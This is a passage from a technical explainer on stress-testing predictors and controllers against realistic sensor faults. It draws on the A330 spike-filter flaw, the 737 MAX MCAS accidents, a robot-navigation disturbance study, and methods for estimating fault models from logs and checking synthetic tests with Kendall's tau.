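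The important spikes were in the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight-control computers received three values and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two differed too much from the median of all three, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected the unit that supplied the value for the rest of the flight.

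A single short spike was therefore harmless. But after the 1.2 seconds, the computers went back to using the current average, even if a second spike was present at that moment. The faulty unit sent spikes of about 50° while the true angle was about 2°, so the average of the two values was about 26°. This activated the stall protection, which pushed the nose down.

Engineers wrote both this filter and the Boeing 737 MAX software described below by hand, so neither case is evidence about how trained predictors behave. Both still show what kinds of input a sensor can produce.

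If ε is based on the instrument's accuracy, a change of 48° is far outside the cube, so a worst-case test would not include it. Raising ε to 50° would include the sequence, but a gradient search would still struggle to find it, because the search cannot learn from small changes to the readings that a spike 1.2 seconds after another would get through.

Whether a spike mixture would find the flaw depends on p. Suppose readings arrive every 0.1 seconds and a filter holds its output for 12 readings after a spike, then accepts the next reading, whatever it is. At p = 0.02, the filter accepts a spike about once every five minutes, so a short random test would expose the flaw. At the SensorScope rate of 0.01%, it accepts one about once every 116 days. Spikes arrive much faster during a burst, so a tester who calibrated p to the average rate over a sensor's whole life would probably miss the flaw.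 The bureau knew of no other such pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours of A330 and A340 aircraft.

### Errors that return through a control loop

In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, which killed 346 people, the angle-of-attack error persisted. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 21° higher than the right. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its 2019 final report that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated the left sensor. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the left sensor jumped to 74.5° soon after take-off while the right showed about 15°, according to Ethiopia's preliminary report.

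A control function called MCAS pushed the nose down when the angle of attack appeared too high, and it used only one of the two sensors at a time. It could activate again five seconds after the pilots countered it with their trim switches. Because the false reading persisted, MCAS kept pushing the nose down after the pilots' corrections.

Holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds, as the A330 did, would not have helped against an offset that lasted for minutes, but comparing the two sensors would have revealed the disagreement. An offset of 21° lies outside any cube based on the sensor's accuracy, and independent spikes would almost never reproduce it. A test that shifted every reading by 21° would have triggered MCAS, but on a fixed recording it would not have shown the repeated struggle between MCAS and the pilots. Showing that requires a simulation in which each output affects the next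 reading.

Persistent errors are especially dangerous in a loop because they can accumulate, as a constant offset does in the recursive filter described earlier. After 100 uncorrected pushes of 0.1 m, a vehicle is 10 m off course if every push is to the same side, but typically only 1 m off if each goes left or right at random.

*Knocked Off Course* (Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar, 2026) compared persistent and fluctuating pushes in simulation, using three models that steer a robot towards a moving target from camera images and a written description. In the "current" scenario, a constant push moved the robot in one direction throughout an episode. The "gust" scenario used random pushes that averaged zero, and in the "veer" scenario the robot turned slightly to one side whenever it moved forward. The table gives the share of clean success that each model lost at the highest severity (48%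 of a reference step or turn).

| Model | Clean success rate | Lost to current | Lost to gusts | Lost to veer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 61.6% | 66% | 36% | 54% |
| LightNav-0 | 91.5% | 47% | 19% | 7% |
| OmTrackVLA | 78.0% | 59% | 33% | 80% |

All three models lost far more to the steady current than to gusts of equal size. Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that persistence, not the size of the displacement, makes an environmental disturbance harmful, but their own results limit this conclusion. LightNav-0 lost little to persistent veer, apparently because it corrected gradual turns while it could still see the target. A single sudden turn that removed the target from view hurt every model more than the current did, reducing clean success by 81% to 95% in the episodes where it occurred. Spreading the same turn over several camera frames reduced LightNav-0's loss from 91% to 44%.

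These disturbances moved the robot but left its camera images accurate, so d, as defined here, was zero throughout. The study supports testing the persistence and timing of disturbances in closed-loop systems, but it does not measure the effect of a faulty sensor.

### Estimating the test settings from fault logs

To calibrate either test, an engineer needs to know the error of each recorded reading. Measuring that error requires a reference, such as a second instrument beside the first or a calibration check before and after use. A log that lists only error codes is not enough to determine ε or the spike size.

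An engineer might use readings from outside known fault episodes to set the magnitude bound ε at the level that 99.9% of their absolute errors stay below. If the errors were independent, about 10% of windows of 100 readings would still contain an error above ε. If large errors instead persisted across consecutive readings, fewer windows would exceed the bound, but those that did would contain more errors above it.

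A single probability p is not enough to describe faults, because it combines how often they start with how long they last. A two-state model separates these. At each reading, a healthy sensor becomes faulty with probability a, and a faulty one recovers with probability b. The average fault lasts 1/b readings, and the share of faulty readings is a/(a + b).

When 2% of readings are faulty, isolated spikes affect 87% of 100-reading windows. That share falls to about 11% if the average fault lasts 20 readings, and to about 2% if it lasts 2,000. A tester who knew only the 2% fault rate could not tell these cases apart. To model shared failures, the tester can let one fault process switch several channels at once.

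Fault sizes can come directly from the recorded episodes. For long faults, copying the whole error sequence onto clean windows is better than drawing each error separately, because it keeps the drift or the spacing of the spikes. Errors that depend on the reading, such as scaling errors, need a formula that recalculates them for the new window.

Fault-detection software can distort all these estimates. On the SensorScope data, one of Sharma and colleagues' forecasting methods found 76.7% of the spikes but mistakenly flagged 3% of all readings. Since only about 0.01% of readings had spikes, an engineer who estimated p from its alarms would overestimate it by a factor of about 300. A detector with a high threshold instead misses small spikes, so its log contains too few spikes and makes the typical spike look larger than it is.

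The uncertainty in an estimated failure rate depends on the number of independent episodes, not the number of readings. The Intel battery failure affected 54 nodes but counts as one event when estimating how often such failures occur. The SensorScope record contains no noise faults or constant faults in about 32 station-years. By the 3/N rule, such faults could still occur as often as once every 11 station-years, even if the stations were independent.

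No log will contain every possible fault. In *Spatiotemporal Models for Data Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Environmental Monitoring Campaigns*, Dereszynski and Dietterich argue that the set of possible faults is unbounded, so modelling each one separately is impractical. They instead model normal behaviour and treat departures from it as anomalies. This helps operators detect unfamiliar faults, but testers still have to decide which disturbances to apply.

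### Checking the tests against recorded faults

A synthetic test is useful for choosing a predictor if it ranks the candidates in the same order as a test on real faults would. To check this, the tester ranks several predictors on recorded faults with known true values, then ranks them again on the synthetic test. Kendall's tau measures how closely the two rankings agree. To calculate it, the tester counts the pairs of predictors that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs.

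The four example predictors form six pairs. If the recorded fault is an offset of 0.5 in the latest ten readings, the spike mixture ranks five pairs in the same order as the fault does and the sixth is tied, so tau is 0.83. If the offset covers the latest 60 readings, tau falls to 0.17 because the mean beats the median and several predictors tie. For the worst-case test, tau is 0.33 with the ten-reading offset and 0.17 with the 60-reading offset. The same synthetic test can therefore match the ranking under short faults much better than under long ones.

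Four predictors are also too few for a convincing check, since two random rankings of four without ties agree completely one time in 24. With ten predictors, that would happen by chance about one time in 3.6 million. The tester should set the severity of the synthetic faults on one group of sensors and check the rankings on another, or the agreement may come from the tuning.

Few researchers have compared synthetic and recorded disturbances directly. In an early example, *DOB-Net*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained an underwater controller in simulation on disturbances made of sine waves with random amplitude, period and phase. They then tested it on both simulated disturbances and ones recorded aboard a vehicle in a water tank. Those disturbances were forces on the vehicle, so the study shows a way to validate synthetic disturbances but provides no evidence about sensor errors.

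Attarha and Förster trained two kinds of fault-detecting classifier on synthetic faults and tested them on readings from real failing sensors. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on an aged or overheated humidity sensor.

| Training faults | Support vector machine | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | 70.5% | 42.3% |
| Noise | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| Scaling | 79.3% | 83.5% |
| Scaling and noise | 79.1% | 86.4% |
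| Offset, scaling and noise | 84.4% | 75.3% |
| Real faults | 85.3% | 62.3% |

Attarha and Förster recommend combining all three kinds of error. For the support vector machine, the combination did almost as well as training on real faults. The convolutional network did better with scaling and noise alone, and worse with real faults than with several synthetic ones, which suggests that its training was unreliable. The support vector machine trained on noise got the same reported scores as a classifier that gives every reading the same label. Attarha and Förster also adjusted the size of each synthetic fault and reported the best results, so the figures may be optimistic.

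Windmann and colleagues' benchmark for forecasters still relies on simulated faults, so its rankings need the same check. Even if the rankings agreed, that wouldn't establish how large the errors are. For example, a synthetic test could pick the best of ten forecasters and still predict one failure a year for a sensor that causes one a week.
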